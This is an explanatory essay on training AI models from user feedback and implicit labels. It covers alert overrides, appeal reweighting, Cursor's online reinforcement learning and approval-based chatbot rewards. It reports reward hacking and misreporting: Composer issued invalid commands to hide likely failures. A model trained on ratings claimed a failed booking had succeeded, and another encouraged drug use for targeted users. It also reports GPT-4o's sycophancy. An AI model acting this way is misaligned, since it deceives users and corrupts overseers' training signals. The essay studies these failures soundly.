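*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining a model on data containing its own outputs can improve its performance while amplifying bias. The bias was more stable when the model was well calibrated, meaning its outputs matched the frequencies in the data.

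### Using predicted overrides to hide alerts

Organisations can also train a model to predict which alerts people will override, then stop showing those alerts. This could reduce alert fatigue, but it assumes that an alert likely to be overridden is wrong. In Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study, doctors heeded 220 of every 1,000 kidney alerts and wrongly dismissed about 686. A hospital that hid all kidney alerts would therefore hide those that doctors heeded as well as those they should have heeded.

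*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) tested how well models could predict which reviews from CodeRabbit, an AI code review tool, developers would reject. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to label developers' responses and trained smaller models on 30,776 reviews. The best model caught 87% of the rejected reviews with 68% precision, so about a third of the reviews it flagged were ones developers hadn't rejected. A company that hid every flagged review would lose those, along with some useful reviews that developers did reject, because developers often rejected valid maintenance suggestions that didn't fit their own practices.

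Such a model can also learn the user's habits instead of the quality of the advice. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to go to developers with higher past acceptance rates. A hospital model that learned the same pattern might hide the most alerts from the doctors who dismiss them most carelessly.

Hiding an alert also prevents the hospital from learning whether anyone would have heeded it. A hospital could keep showing a small random share of the alerts it would otherwise hide, as long as it never hides the most dangerous ones. It could also train the model on experts' judgements of whether each override was appropriate. That would cost more than using the override log, but the labels would be much closer to what the hospital wants to know.

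### Correcting the labels

If the insurer knows how likely each group is to contest an error, it can give more weight to errors from the quieter group:

weight of a reversed denial = 1 ÷ (chance that a wrongful denial is appealed × chance that the appeal succeeds)

Each reversal in Group A then counts as 1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.9), or about 2.8 errors, and each one in Group B as about 11.1. Group A's 180 reversals and Group B's 45 therefore each count as 500 errors. The insurer reduces the weight of the remaining denials so that each group still totals 5,000.

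This correction only works if every kind of error has some chance of being contested, which statisticians call the positivity assumption. As with complaint counts, weighting also magnifies random variation. Group B's corrected total could easily fall between about 360 and 640, compared with 440 to 560 for Group A. If some reversals were acts of goodwill, each one in Group B would add 11 false errors to the group's total.

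Positive–unlabelled learning treats silence as missing information. Reversed denials are the "positives", and all the others are unlabelled, so they may be right or wrong. The simplest version trains a model to predict reversals, then adjusts its output:

chance that a denial is wrong = predicted chance of reversal ÷ chance that a wrongful denial gets reversed

This version assumes that the same share of wrongful denials is reversed for everyone. In the example, the insurer reversed 225 of the 1,000 wrongful denials, or 22.5%. Dividing by 22.5% gives the right error rate overall but the wrong rate for each group, and Group A's error rate still appears to be four times Group B's.

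| Method | Estimate for Group A | Estimate for Group B | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count silence as correct | 3.6% | 0.9% | People successfully contest every error |
| Positive–unlabelled learning with one rate | 16% | 4% | Errors in both groups are equally likely to be reversed |
| Weighting with the true rates | 10% | 10% | The insurer knows each group's rate |
| Weighting, with Group B's appeal rate taken to be 20% | 10% | 5% | The same, but one rate is wrong |
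| Random audit of 400 denials per group | 10%, give or take 3 points | 10%, give or take 3 points | Auditors recognise errors |

Another option is to rely on experts where they agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, developed a way to do this when only one expert has seen each case. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions. If it predicts a decision with high confidence, experts probably tend to agree about similar cases. They then check whether the prediction would change much if they gave any one expert's decisions slightly more weight. Without this check, the decisions of a single person who handles all the night calls could look like a consensus. They train the final model on the experts' decisions where the agreement seems genuine, and on recorded outcomes elsewhere.

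The method was tested on calls to a child-abuse hotline. The existing model predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home, but call workers also wanted to find children who needed other help. The new method was significantly more precise for high-risk cases that the removal records missed. It can also help when experts always screen out a certain kind of call, which leaves the model no outcomes to learn from.

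However, the method assumes that experts who agree are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may share a mistaken belief or a prejudice, and that the data alone can't rule this out. Agreement is even weaker evidence if all the experts saw the same model's recommendation before deciding. Decisions that predate the model would avoid that problem, but they may be out of date.

Because each correction depends on assumptions that the training data can't confirm, the insurer needs a random audit to test the result. An audit of 400 denials from each group would find about 40 errors in each, which would clearly contradict a model that put the rates at 3.6% and 0.9%. The insurer should keep these cases out of training, because a model can do well on cases it has learned from. A team that tries dozens of versions on the same audit may also pick one that did well by luck. If the insurer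 also uses audits to calculate weights, it should draw a separate sample for that. It must also audit approvals, in case the next model has become too lenient.

### Coding assistants trained on users' choices

Coding assistants produce far more of these labels than appeals do. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, handles more than 400 million requests a day for suggestions from its Tab model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains the model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score, or reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of being accepted, then

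expected reward for showing it = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when its chance of being accepted is above 25%. This kind of training needs data from the version it is updating, so Cursor releases a new version and collects users' responses to it within about two hours.

Cursor's resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures refer to the same number of requests, programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions in total, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Cursor seems to have removed many distracting suggestions without losing useful ones.

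Acceptance is still an imperfect reward. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says optimising its Copilot assistant heavily for acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the program, and its new model raised that number by 20%.

Cursor uses similar training for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version every five hours. In a test comparing versions on live users, the new model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

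The training also rewarded some bad behaviour. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer gave an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this kept the failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

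The broken commands show a risk in removing doubtful cases from training, as Adam and colleagues did. Their model only predicted outcomes, but a model that learns from rewards can change its behaviour so that its failures are the cases removed.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Meta also used its heart predictions as a reward. Han, Chen and colleagues trained two versions of a Llama model with rewards for predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, giving hearts more weight in one version than in the other. In live tests, the version with the smaller weight received 9.7% more hearts than one trained without the heart reward, and the version with the larger weight received 28% more. If about one reply in 1,000 normally gets a heart, a 28% increase is only about three more hearts per 10,000 replies. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further in the version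 with the larger weight.

The replies became more cheerful, and a model trained with too much weight on hearts could start adding endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Some appropriate refusals also got low predictions, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused a request. Still, the predictions forecast hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Meta could use them to spot a version that users would like less, but not to tell whether its answers were correct.

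OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how similar training contributed to the April 2025 GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT more flattering. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI thinks this reward and other changes, including some to memory and training data, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. It presents this as an early assessment, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

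OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and went ahead because of the positive results from users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

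The user trial was a poor check on the training because both relied partly on thumbs up and thumbs down. If people like flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the numbers looked good.

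A model could also learn to treat different users differently. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book travel for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

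In another setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist. Some wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and rewarded the model for giving it. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A random audit of 200 conversations would include about four of these users.

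The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in safety training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

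Williams and colleagues used simulated users, which they designed to reward harmful replies, and they acknowledge that one of their other settings was unrealistic. Their experiments therefore show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in practice.

### Corrections that users make in conversation

Users also give feedback in their ordinary messages, for example by pointing out a mistake or rephrasing a question. These messages contain more information than a thumbs down, but they are harder to use. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the messages in 109 conversations by hand and found that feedback was common in later messages and mostly negative. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback, it caught only 36% of the messages that contained any, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained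 none. Praise could also be misleading, because in one collection of conversations many of the users who praised a reply were encouraging the chatbot to break its safety rules.

They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that had drawn negative feedback, either with or without access to the feedback, and trained older models on the results. With one set of conversations, giving GPT-4o-mini the feedback raised Vicuna-7B's score from 6.38 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but lowered it from 28.0 to 23.4 on WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones.

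Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such results underestimate the value of feedback because language models grade the answers. They had two models revise replies from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. Yet when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, a language-model judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

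The size of these gains is uncertain. The study used another language model to judge whether each revision had fixed the problem, and on the real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human reviewers. Agreement was much better on replies in which the researchers had planted errors, where feedback raised the success rate from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. The study measured how well models revised individual replies, which is easier than training a model to avoid the same mistakes in future.

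Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that only about 48% of the feedback in real conversations would apply to everyone who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first answer wasn't necessarily wrong, and training on the correction could give everyone vegan recipes. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) addresses this by training on users' corrections together with their earlier conversations, so that a model can learn whose preference each correction reflects. It reports improvements for individual users on reasoning and other tasks.
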